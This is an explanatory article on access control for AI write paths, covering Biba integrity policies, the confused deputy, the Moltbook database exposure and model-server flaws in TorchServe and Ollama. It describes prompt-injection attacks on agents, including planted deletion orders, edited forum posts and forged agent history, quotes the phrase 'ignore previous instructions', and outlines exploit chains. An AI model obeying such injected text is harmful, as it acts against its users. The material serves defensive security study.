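# Authentication and access control for the write paths of AI systems

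## What a write path is, and why changing differs from reading

A deployed AI system consists of a language model and stored data that shapes its answers. The software loads the model from files when it starts. The operator (the company or person who runs the system) gives the model standing instructions, and many operators add a collection of documents for it to answer from. Some systems also keep notes from one conversation to the next. Changing any of these changes the system's later answers, and deciding who may change them is a different problem from deciding who may read them.

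A write path is any route by which someone can change what an AI system will later load, retrieve, remember or obey. A read path is any interface through which someone can query the system or see what it stores, and which its designers did not intend for making changes. Designers are sometimes wrong about what an interface can change, so a read path may also be a write path.

### What an AI system stores

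Model files hold the numerical weights that training produced. The configuration holds settings, such as which model to run and which other programs to connect to. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which a language model receives with every conversation. A knowledge base is a store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system retrieves passages from this store and gives them to the model to answer a question. An AI agent is a model that can also act through tools, such as by sending email or editing files. Agent memory consists of the records an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones.

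An appliance shop with an online assistant might see all of these read and written in an ordinary month:

| Stored part | Someone reads it | Someone writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | An engineer copies the model to a test machine | An engineer replaces the model with a newer one under the same name |
| Configuration | A technician checks which model version is running | A technician points the assistant at a different server |
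| System prompt | A customer coaxes the assistant into printing its instructions | A manager adds a line about holiday opening hours |
| Knowledge base | A customer asks about the warranty, and the assistant retrieves the warranty page | A clerk uploads a revised warranty page |
| Agent memory | The assistant looks up a delivery address from last month | A customer mentions that she has moved, and the assistant saves the new address |

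Most of these writes are routine, and if a shop forbade them all, its assistant would soon be quoting outdated prices. So the shop has to decide who may make which change.

That decision involves two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example through a password or a secret key sent by a program. Authorization determines whether that requester may perform this operation on this object. A service can correctly authenticate an intern's account and still let the intern overwrite the system prompt because nobody wrote a rule against it.

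Confidentiality protects information from unauthorized reading, and integrity protects it from unauthorized change. Information can have integrity in this sense and still be false. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force, counts a system as having integrity if one can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour, whatever the merits of the code. A wrong warranty period is a mistake if the shop's own clerk enters it and a breach of integrity if a stranger does, although the customer reads the same sentence in both cases.

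To tell the two cases apart, the shop needs provenance, a record of where a stored item came from and who or what wrote it. Provenance matters more because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a formal study of how information flows through agents, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) observe that the most principled defences now classify text by its source instead of inspecting its contents.

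### What a writer gains that a reader does not

If a stranger gets into the shop's knowledge base and can only read it, he learns what it contains, but customers still get the same answers as before. If he can write to it, changing one page is enough to give his version to everyone who asks about its subject, perhaps weeks after he has logged off.

*Integrity*, a lecture from a Purdue course on access control, notes that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad information without reading any. An operator can therefore stop a program from leaking a file by denying it read access, but this won't stop the program from corrupting the file if it can still write to it.

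The two protections are also needed for different data. Biba's example for MITRE was a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so keeping it secret has little value. But military logistics depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single sensitivity label cannot express that combination, and Biba concluded that integrity needs its own policy. Similarly, the shop's warranty page is already public, so a system that grants access based only on secrecy would let anyone change it.

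Biba also noted that a mechanism's granularity, meaning how finely it can divide permissions, limits the policies it can enforce. A mechanism that can only open or close a whole file cannot enforce a policy that protects parts of the file. Similarly, a service that issues one key for all operations cannot let the public search its documents without also letting the public replace them.

### How many answers one change reaches

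A rough estimate of the reach of an alteration is a product of four numbers:

affected answers = queries per day × share that use the altered item × success rate × days undetected

The success rate is the fraction of those uses in which the altered item changes the answer as the writer wanted. Suppose a hypothetical assistant receives 10,000 queries a day, one in 200 of them (0.005) draws on the altered page, the alteration works nine times in ten, and nobody notices for 14 days. The number of answers changed is then 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 14 = 630.

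The second factor depends on which part the writer changed. Every conversation uses the system prompt, so its share is 1, and the total comes to 126,000 if the other invented figures stay the same. The last factor is the easiest for an operator to shorten. If somebody had noticed the bad warranty page after one day, it would have affected 45 answers.

A login requirement lowers the chance that a stranger makes the alteration, but it changes none of the four numbers. If the system also records who wrote what, the login may help the operator find the alteration sooner. The estimate also doesn't measure harm. Six hundred wrong answers about opening hours are a nuisance, but one wrong account number for a large payment could cost more than all of them.

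Nor does the estimate show that writing is always the worse danger. Biba's own claim was hedged: malicious modification of crucial information *can*, in some circumstances, matter more than its disclosure. A leak has a permanence that an alteration lacks. Once someone has copied a patient's file, no one can recall the copy. An operator who finds a falsified page can put the old one back, provided that a clean copy exists and that the operator knows which copy is clean. (This repairs the store. The 630 customers still have their wrong answers, and some of them will have acted on them.)

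Read access can also lead to write access, because some of the data a system stores gives access to other things. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on agent security, describes an agent that captures an administrator's credentials during a debugging session and later reuses them in production code. Anyone who could read the agent's stored copy of those credentials could make any change the administrator can. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed agent credentials in 2026. Treating reading as harmless is therefore safe only where the readable material contains no credentials.

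### Secrecy rules and their mirror image

Much of the theory behind these distinctions comes from work on military computers in the 1970s, which was first concerned with keeping secrets. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely in a general model of a computer. The model that grew out of this work has subjects (users or the programs that act for them) and objects (such as files), each with a security level. A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's, and may modify it only if the subject's level is no higher.

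The second rule, which stops a general's program from writing to a public notice, is less obvious than the first. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained that a program that can read a secret file and write to a public one at the same time might copy the secret across. The public file would then contain secret material under a public label, so the system has to refuse the combination beforehand. Bell allowed exceptions only for subjects that had been shown never to mix levels in this way.

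Biba's strict integrity policy, in the report for MITRE, turns both rules round. Write il(s) for the integrity level of a subject s and il(o) for that of an object o. Then:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A subject may read only objects of equal or higher integrity and may write only objects of equal or lower integrity. Biba called this the "dual" of the secrecy policy.

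The writing rule stops an untrusted program from altering a trusted file directly, while the reading rule deals with indirect damage. Biba explained the difference with two ways of killing a person, stabbing him and poisoning his food. Keeping the attacker away from the victim prevents the stabbing, but to avoid being poisoned, the victim must be careful about what he eats.

Together, the two rules prevent bad information from moving to a higher level. Suppose a subject reads object 1 and then writes object 2. The reading rule requires the subject's level to be no higher than object 1's, and the writing rule requires object 2's level to be no higher than the subject's. Object 2 is therefore at or below the level of object 1. The same reasoning applies to a chain of reads and writes of any length. As Biba acknowledged, this protection depends on someone having assigned the levels correctly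 at the start.

### A chatbot that reads the open web

Suppose the shop's assistant now has a web browser. The system prompt and the knowledge base have integrity level 3, and a web page that anyone can publish has level 1. The assistant is allowed to save useful findings to the knowledge base, so the writing rule requires it to have level 3 too. A customer asks how the shop's dishwasher compares with a rival's, and the assistant opens one of these public pages. The reading rule requires that 3 ≤ 1, which is false, so the assistant breaks Biba's rule by opening the page, before it does anything with the contents.

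Lowering the assistant to level 1 would permit the reading, but the assistant could then no longer write to the knowledge base. If it keeps both abilities, content from any web page could reach the shop's documents.

If the rule is enforced strictly, an agent cannot use the open web at all. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where trusted and untrusted content appear side by side. Distrusting the whole screen would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. The paper proposes masking the screen and uncovering only what the agent can trust, based on who can influence the displayed text, regardless of who wrote it.

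Biba also offered two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this policy to agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorize an action that requires high integrity. Biba found the policy disagreeable in practice because a program could lock itself out of the files it had to modify and would have to restart to regain its rights. This may be less of a drawback for a chatbot, which can easily start a new session, but it is still a problem for a customer who wants the assistant to read a page and act on it in the same session.

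The other looser policy, the ring policy, keeps the writing rule and drops the reading rule. Subjects may read anything but must check it themselves. An assistant that browses freely and relies on its own judgement works much like this, and its judgement is the weak point. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on agents that browse, quotes OpenAI's concession that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Text can also do damage without giving orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read data to decide anything, so the data can distort the decision even if the agent never mistakes them for a command. A review of the rival dishwasher that is full of lies would be enough to cause this.

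### Who may change the rules, and by what procedure

Besides fixed levels, Biba discussed access control lists, which name the users who may read or modify each object. In Multics, the operating system Biba was working on, a file's list was stored in the directory above it, so anyone who could modify the directory could add his own name to the list. Anyone who can edit such a list can therefore gain permission to edit whatever the list protects, so an AI system's table of user rights is one of its write paths.

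In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that data integrity is the primary concern in the core of business computing, the part that runs operations and controls assets. Their policy follows business practice and rests on two ideas. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that people change data only through approved procedures. For example, a bank clerk moves money by running a transfer that takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, rather than by typing in new balances. The second is separation of duty, under which no single person controls every step of a sensitive change.

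For a system prompt, this might mean that one employee drafts a change, a second approves it, and only a release program is allowed to write the live version. A thief with one employee's password could then propose a bad prompt but could not install it. The arrangement slows urgent corrections, and it fails if one person holds both accounts or two people collude. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) credits Biba for its rule that binds a memory's authority to its origin, and Clark and Wilson for its requirement that at least two independent parties back a memory before it gains more authority.

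### The confused deputy

Each of these schemes assumes that the program making a change is acting for the right person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" in which that assumption failed at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory.

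One customer told the compiler to write his debugging output to the billing file. He had no right to write in that directory, but the operating system checked only the compiler's right. The compiler had it, so the system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its own legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Programming the compiler to reject the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

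In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in outside content such as a web page or an email. Siu and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem in agent form. In one of their examples, a logged-in user asks a research assistant to summarize a public web page. The page contains a sentence, presented as coming from an authorized administrator, that orders the deletion of all the summaries stored on the account. The user has the right to request that deletion, but text on a web page carries no such authority. If the assistant obeys, the deletion request reaches the storage service under the user's valid login and passes a check of identity and rights. Hardy's compiler at least received the customer's file name and its own in separate places. A language model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and Siu and colleagues stress that nothing in a text can establish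 whether it came from an authenticated source.

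## Moltbook: reading was closed before writing

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer. According to Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, these agents can manage the user's files and connect to messaging apps. The user tells the agent to join and can then leave it alone. The software wakes the agent at intervals of four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post, according to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

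These agents load stored forum posts later, so anyone who can alter a post has a write path into them. In the site's first days, anyone on the internet could alter posts. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the cloud security company Wiz discovered this independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported O'Reilly's finding, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the more detailed account.

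### A public key and a missing rule

Schlicht has said that AI wrote all of the site's code. The site kept its data in Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets other programs reach them over the web. A web page that connects directly to such a database includes the database's address and a key in its code, where any visitor can find them. Wiz found Moltbook's address and key within minutes.

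Supabase intends this kind of key to be public, so its visibility was not in itself a mistake. Wiz compares it to a project identifier. The key identifies the database a request is for but not who is making the request, so a request that carries only this key is unauthenticated, and rules inside the database have to provide the protection.

Those rules are called row-level security. A row-level policy states which rows of a database table a requester may use, where a row might hold a single post. Supabase's *Row Level Security*, the company's guide for developers, compares a policy to a condition added to every query. For example, a policy can limit a request for all private messages to those that belong to the person asking.

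PostgreSQL makes two checks. Grants determine whether a class of users, such as visitors who have not logged in, may perform an operation on a table. Policies then determine which rows the operation may touch. If row-level security is off, PostgreSQL checks only the grants, and Supabase warns that on existing projects, logged-out visitors can read, insert, update and delete rows in a new table by default. If row-level security is on and no policies have been written, the public key gives no access to any rows.

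Each operation needs its own policy because the database has something different to judge in each case:

- For reading, it looks at the existing rows and decides which ones the requester may see.
- For inserting, there is no existing row, so it examines the new one, for instance to make sure that the requester is not creating a post in someone else's name.
- For updating, it examines both. The old row must be one the requester may change, and the new version must also be allowed, or a user could reassign the row to another owner.

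A forum's read policy can let everyone see every post while its write policies let an agent add posts only under its own name and edit only those posts. PostgreSQL's documentation gives a similar example, in which ordinary users may view every row in a table of accounts but update only their own.

Moltbook needed to check that an agent owned a post before letting it edit that post; a login alone would not have been enough. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who investigated the site, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. If Moltbook had let any logged-in agent edit posts, each of those accounts could have edited every post on the site.

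### The repairs, by the clock

To test the database, Wiz requested a few rows from the table of agents. With row-level security working, it should have received an empty list or an error. It received the secret API keys of the site's most popular agents, the strings by which an agent proves its identity to Moltbook. The researchers went on to map about 4.75 million exposed records. Wiz's timeline shows how the repair went:

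| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing row-level security and the exposed table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
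| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed tables, one of them full of email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

For 75 minutes after the first fix, a stranger could no longer read the agents' keys but could still rewrite anything the agents had posted. Nagli proved this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice saying it was a disclosure test. The 00:44 fix removed everyone's write access, including his, so he could not restore the original. Moltbook's team deleted the altered post a few hours later.

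The first two fixes mostly covered tables that held private data. Posts are public, so anyone who ranks tables by secrecy will put them last, even though agents read them. Biba's database of transport routes had the same combination of low secrecy and high need for integrity. Wiz does not explain why Moltbook's team worked in this order, but the team may have followed the order in which the researchers noticed the problems. Their first report concerned leaked keys and emails, and they noticed that posts could be edited two and a half hours later. The team had also not closed all reading by 00:44, because the email table remained open until the last fix.

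A routine test could have caught the problem earlier. Supabase tells developers to test all four operations on every exposed table, both logged in and logged out, and to confirm which operations each user may and may not perform. When a policy hides a row from an update, the database changes nothing and raises no error, so the tester has to read the row again to confirm it is intact.

### What an edited post could do

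An edited post could carry a prompt injection to any agent that read it. In *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, Roytburg (2026) notes that many of these agents had access to their users' files, passwords and online services, and warns that "potentially millions of agents" could act on planted instructions.

That number is probably too high. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents at the time, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. Li's data for the first fourteen days contain posts or comments from 55,932 agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents in a larger collection of over four million posts. These counts leave out agents that read without posting, but they suggest an audience in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

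How many agents an edit reached would depend on how long it stayed up. If agents checked in every four hours at evenly spread times, about 5% of them would have visited in the 13 minutes between Wiz's discovery and the fix. But blocking new edits doesn't undo earlier ones. Nagli's harmless notice stayed up for a few more hours, long enough for most agents on that schedule to visit the site, though not necessarily to open that post.

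Whether the agents would have obeyed is less certain. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports that attacks on Moltbook's agents succeeded even though the agents ran on frontier models. Those attacks use posts that gain visibility through upvotes from other agents, so they require no access to the database. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to get an agent to publish a fraudulent system broadcast on a simulated Moltbook, but the agent refused. It also ignored instructions hidden in an image. This test covered one agent, and mostly whether it would spread hostile text, so it is weak evidence of how tens of thousands of differently configured agents would have reacted to reading such text.

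Wiz describes no misuse by anyone else, but says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and karma scores (the site's measure of reputation) from the period when the database was open. The lack of a reported attack is weak evidence that none took place. Two parties found the flaw within days of the launch, and others may have found it too. An edit made with the public key alone would have reached the database as an anonymous request, so even a complete log of changes would not have shown who made them.

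### Posting, editing and impersonating

There were three ways for an outsider to put text in front of Moltbook's agents, and only two of them depended on the flaw.

The site itself let anyone post under their own account. It did not check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could publish with a simple web request. People also used this access to post hostile text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments for phrases typical of attempts to manipulate agents, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 5,105 matches, though such a search also catches agents that are only discussing these attacks. Li cites a separate analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content.

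An attacker with the public key could edit someone else's post because the update policy was missing. This was more useful than posting from a new account, since a new post has no votes and an unknown author, and few agents may ever see it. By rewriting a popular post, the attacker could keep its votes and publish under a name that other agents may already follow.

Posting as another agent required that agent's API key, and the open table held about 1.5 million of these keys. Anyone who could read the table could copy a key without changing anything in the database, then use it to post as that agent through the site's normal interface. Row-level security could not have stopped such a post, because the request would have been identified as coming from the agent itself.

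In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly said this could be worse than ordinary impersonation because agents on Moltbook read and trust their own past posts. Someone with an agent's key could write instructions into that history, and the agent might follow them on its next visit as if they were its own earlier thoughts. He added that the table exposed the codes for claiming new accounts, so an attacker could have taken over any of the 1.47 million accounts whose owners had not yet verified them.

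Anyone who had already copied the keys still had this power after the table was secured at 23:29. Only replacing the keys could remove it. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed Moltbook had not done so, because it would lock out every agent and the site might have no way to send out new keys. Li reports that Moltbook did reset every agent's credentials by the time it came back online on 3 February, after about 44 hours offline, so owners had to notice the outage and reconnect their agents by hand. About three quarters of the agents Li had classified as autonomous did not appear in the data again, although some may have left for other reasons.

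### Is writing "far greater risk"?

Wiz, which sells cloud security, concluded from the case that write access introduces "far greater risk" than data exposure alone. It presents this as a lesson from experience and gives no measurement to support it.

The way Moltbook works gives the claim some support. A thief has to exploit each stolen email address separately, but an edited post needs no further effort because agents read it on their own schedule. Some of those agents can act on their users' computers, so one edit could have harmed many people who had never shared anything private on the site.

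Yet editing gave attackers less than it would have on a site where outsiders could not post, because anyone could already publish hostile text on Moltbook. The flaw let them put that text in a prominent place and under someone else's name, and the leaked keys also let them use someone else's name.

The leak also did damage that was harder to undo than an edited post. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. Moltbook could reset its own keys, but it could not cancel those credentials or take back the roughly 35,000 exposed email addresses. Of these addresses, 29,631 came from people who had signed up for a planned developer product, and more than 6,000 belonged to agents' owners, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026).

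Whether this case fits Wiz's claim therefore depends largely on the word "alone". If it restricts the comparison to leaks that give no further access, such as the leak of email addresses, the case fits reasonably well. But the most serious part of this leak was the agents' keys, which let anyone who read them write as any agent on the site. An operator who used Wiz's ranking to decide what to fix first would have blocked edits to the posts and left those keys exposed for longer. Moltbook's team was right to secure the agents' table early, but it should have blocked edits to the posts at the same time.

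Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026), and the site is still running. *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (Exame, 2026), an analysis from early October, found 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its sample from June to September. Moltbook now advises agents to check in every 30 minutes, so an altered post would reach them much sooner than in January.

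## TorchServe and Ollama: who may load or replace a model

Outsiders could change the text that agents read at Moltbook, but on a model server they may be able to change the model itself. A model server is a program that loads a model into memory, usually on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), and answers requests from other programs over a network. The appliance shop could run its website on an ordinary computer and send each customer's question to the one machine with expensive GPUs.

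Such a server receives two kinds of request. An inference request sends a model an input, such as a question, and gets back an output. A management request registers, replaces or deletes a model. The security company Oligo writes a model as a function, F(x) = y. An inference request supplies x and receives y, while a management request changes F for everyone who uses the model afterwards. The shop's website only needs to make inference requests.

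### ShellTorch: from an open port to running code

TorchServe, which Amazon and Meta maintained together, serves models built with the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It uses two network ports, 8080 for inference requests and 8081 for management requests. Through port 8081, a user can register and delete models, change how many processes run each one, and choose the default version, according to PyTorch's *Management API*. An operator could open 8080 to the website and block 8081 with a firewall, but neither port required a login, so anyone who could reach 8081 could manage the models.

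In July 2023, Oligo reported a chain of flaws in TorchServe to Amazon and Meta and later published it under the name ShellTorch.

The chain began with the management port. According to PyTorch's documentation, only programs on the same machine could reach it, at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The configuration file supplied with TorchServe instead used 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from any network the machine is attached to. The startup script for Docker, a system for packaging programs with everything they need to run, printed 127.0.0.1 whatever the real setting was. An operator who checked both the documentation and the startup message would have wrongly concluded that other machines could not reach the port.

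The second flaw was in how the server downloads models. A user can register a model by giving the server a web address to download it from, a feature meant mainly for a company's own cloud storage. The allowed_urls setting restricts these addresses, but by default it accepted all of them, and the documentation listed it under performance tuning. A stranger could therefore make the server download a file from the stranger's machine into its model folder. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send a request the outsider has chosen. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2023-43654, and Rapid7, another security company, gives the affected versions as 0.1.0 to 0.8.1.

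After downloading a model archive, TorchServe loaded it and ran its handler, a Python file that prepares the model's input and formats its output. A stranger's code therefore ran with the server's rights. Oligo found two more ways to run code on the server through an archive. The library that read an archive's settings file would create any Java object the file named, including objects that fetch and run further code. TorchServe also unpacked archives without checking that their files stayed inside the model's folder, so an archive could overwrite programs elsewhere on the machine.

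Oligo demonstrated the full attack on test installations. To find exposed servers, it searched Censys, a catalogue of machines on the internet, for a distinctive error message that the management port returns, and got thousands of results. It also reports finding "tens of thousands" of exposed addresses with its own scanner. The error message shows that the port was reachable, but not that the full attack would have worked on that server. The evidence Oligo describes therefore does not fully support its opening claim that the flaws gave its researchers complete access to thousands of servers. Oligo names no victim of a real attack, but the danger was a practical risk because Rapid7 soon added a working attack to Metasploit, its public toolkit for security testers.

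### Why loading a model can mean running code

To run a model, a server needs a large file of numbers, along with instructions for how they fit together and how to turn data such as a customer's photograph into suitable input. TorchServe's archives supply those instructions as Python code, and PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns operators that the server will execute whatever code it finds there. The policy for the PyTorch framework as a whole also states that "Pytorch models are programs".

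Even a model's weights file may contain code. Kroll (2024), a consultancy that tested TorchServe's security, inserted a command into a pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle consists of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. In a second test, Kroll added a command to the Python code of an image classifier. The altered model ran the command and still classified a photograph of a kitten sensibly, with "tabby" as its first guess, so an operator who checked only the model's answers would not have noticed the change.

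The right to register a model on such a server is thus close to the right to install software on it. An attacker who has it can do much more than spoil the answers, since the code can also read the questions that customers send and any passwords the server holds. (A flaw in Chroma, a database used for knowledge bases, also ran code that came with a model.)

A login keeps strangers from registering models, but an authorized engineer may still pick a bad one. Oligo uploaded a model with a malicious settings file to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found that the site had not scanned that file. PyTorch tells operators to check that a model archive is authentic, and warns that running TorchServe in a container, such as a Docker container, does not guarantee isolation. The operator therefore needs to verify where the model came from as well as who asked to load it.

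TorchServe needs to run a handler in order to work, but nothing in its design required it to accept one from anyone who asked. Kroll finds it hard to call these behaviours vulnerabilities because TorchServe was designed this way, but that reasoning is fair only for running the handler.

### How TorchServe separated the two rights

The fixes took about a year. TorchServe 0.8.2, released in August 2023, warned users about the download setting but did not change it. Meta corrected the management port's address that October.

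TorchServe also offered the same management functions through gRPC, a second protocol by which programs exchange requests. Kroll found that until version 0.11 the gRPC ports listened on every network, again contrary to the documentation. Kroll also found a way around the address restrictions. If an operator allowed models from only one folder, a request for a file outside it returned an error only after the server had copied the file into its trusted store. A second request could then load the file from there.

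TorchServe 0.11.1, released in July 2024, required a key by default. The server creates one key for inference, one for management, and a third for renewing the other two. The inference and management keys expire after 60 minutes unless the operator changes the setting. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* explains that an owner can give only the inference key to people who should only use models already loaded. The keys therefore provide authorization as well as authentication, but the authorization is coarse because everyone with the management key can change every model. If several people share that key, it does not identify which of them made a change.

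TorchServe now also refuses by default to register or delete models once it is running. One reason, according to PyTorch's *Model API Control*, is that a user might upload malicious code "in the form of a model". The server loads only the models named in the start command. Write access now depends on the machine's own accounts, and anyone who can edit the start command or the stored archives can still change what the server loads.

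The sources disagree about whether TorchServe restricts model downloads by default. According to Kroll, version 0.11.1 refuses models from remote addresses until the operator lists the permitted ones. PyTorch's security policy, which lists 0.11.1 as the supported version, still describes TorchServe as accepting models from all addresses by default. Given the false statement about port 8081, an operator would do well to test the default on the installed copy.

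Few people will benefit from these defaults for long, because PyTorch no longer maintains TorchServe and plans no further security patches. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded the project as archived in August 2025. The quick-start commands for language models on the project's page also turn off the key check.

### Ollama: one entrance for both kinds of request

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. It receives inference and management requests through the same port, 11434, and Ollama tells users that this local interface requires no authentication. Its reference page, *API*, lists the operations, and they sort roughly as follows:

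| Operation | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Generate, chat | Produces text with a model | Read |
| Embeddings | Turns text into numbers that represent its meaning | Read |
| List, show, running models, version | Reports what the server holds | Read |
| Create | Builds a model from an existing one or from uploaded files | Write |
| Copy | Stores a model under another name | Write |
| Delete | Removes a model | Write |
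| Pull | Downloads a model from a registry, an online store of models | Write |
| Push | Uploads a model to a registry | Sends stored data out |

Ollama's push operation is strictly a read path because it doesn't change the server's models, but it sends out an entire model at once. An operator who blocked only the operations that change models would leave push open.

To separate the operations in these rows, the operator has to put a proxy in front of Ollama that receives each request first and passes on only the permitted ones. A firewall that filters by port can't separate them because they all share one port. Filtering by the type of web request also fails because, according to Ollama's documentation, generating text, showing a model's details, copying a model and creating one all use POST, the standard type for sending data to a server. Listing the operations that outsiders may use is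 safer than listing those they may not, since a future version could add a write operation that the second list lacks.

Ollama's create operation has a field for a system prompt to embed in the new model. *Create a model* shows how to take an existing model, instruct it to be Mario, and save the result under a new name. The page's list of security requirements for the request is empty. Applications choose a model by its name, and Ollama suggests copying a local model to the name "claude-3-5-sonnet" so that tools expecting that model will accept the local one.

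Together, these functions let an outsider who can reach the port change what an application's users are told. The outsider could delete the shop's model and create another under the same name, with the same weights and an added instruction to send customers to a different repair firm. An application that sends its own system prompt with every request might be unaffected, but an outsider could also replace the weights. Ollama does not log requests by default, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a 2026 survey by LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for insecure services. So the owner might have no record of the replacement. The survey does not report that anyone has done this, or include it in its list of what outsiders can do, which covers stealing computing power, stealing models and taking over the machine.

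A 2024 flaw in Ollama let an attacker take over a server by having it pull a model from a hostile registry. Ollama accepted a file path where the registry should have supplied a checksum, a short code for verifying a download, so the registry could write files anywhere on the server and then run code with full rights. LeakIX estimates that about 1,000 of the servers it found, or one in twelve, still had the flaw. As with TorchServe, the attack required that a stranger could tell the server where to fetch a model.

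### CVE-2026-7482: a write path that leaked memory

In May 2026, the data security company Cyera published a flaw in Ollama that let attackers use the create and push operations to obtain other people's conversations. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) traces the flaw to an unchecked number. An uploaded model file declares how many values it contains, and Ollama relied on that number when converting the values to a different precision, without comparing it with the actual amount of data. If the number was far too high, the server read past the end of the data into adjacent memory and saved everything it read as part of the new model. The attacker could then use push to send that model to their own machine.

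Cyera tried this on a test server while three users were chatting with a model. The resulting "model" contained users' messages, system prompts and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and they often include passwords and API keys. Cyera reports no theft from a real server. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that neither operation had authentication. It lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 from Echo, the organisation that registered the flaw. Echo rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as none. Cyera scored the flaw 9.1, and the software company Red Hat rates it "Important". Unlike at Moltbook, where read access led to write access, permission to create a model here gave access to data that no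 read operation was meant to return. An operator who left model creation open because the stored models were public and easy to restore would have missed this risk.

LeakIX concedes that authentication does not prevent such bugs, but argues that without it, anyone who can reach the server can exploit any future flaw in Ollama. This bug supports that argument. But if every employee's login allowed every operation, an employee could still have collected colleagues' prompts. Preventing that requires a rule that only administrators may create and push models, which is the division TorchServe had made with its two keys.

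Users also learned of the problem late. Cyera reported it on 2 February, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The next day Cyera warned that if Ollama released the fix without labelling it as a security update, users would not know to install it quickly. The public catalogue entry did not appear until May, after Cyera had spent weeks getting no result from the usual registration route and turned to Echo.

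### Three counts of exposed servers

LeakIX's scanner found 12,269 Ollama servers on the public internet that answered without authentication. The figure includes only servers that this one scanner could reach at about the time of the survey.

In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts. They counted every distinct host seen at any time during 293 days of scanning, so a server that was online for one weekend counts as much as one that ran all year, and a machine that changes its address may be counted more than once. The figure is a better estimate of how many installations have been exposed at some point than of how many an attacker could reach today.

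Cyera's figure of about 300,000, which The Hacker News repeated as "over 300,000", is about 24 times LeakIX's count. Neither Cyera's advisory nor its technical report explains how the company got the number. Different scanning methods and periods might explain part of the gap, but nobody can check how much without knowing Cyera's method.

Some of the servers in these counts would already have had version 0.17.1 or later, so none of the counts gives the number vulnerable to CVE-2026-7482. LeakIX's figure is the best-supported estimate of how many servers strangers can use at a given moment, though it is probably too low because one scanner will miss some servers. Even 12,269 servers shows that many people run this local tool where outsiders can reach it.

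### Does a personal tool need a login?

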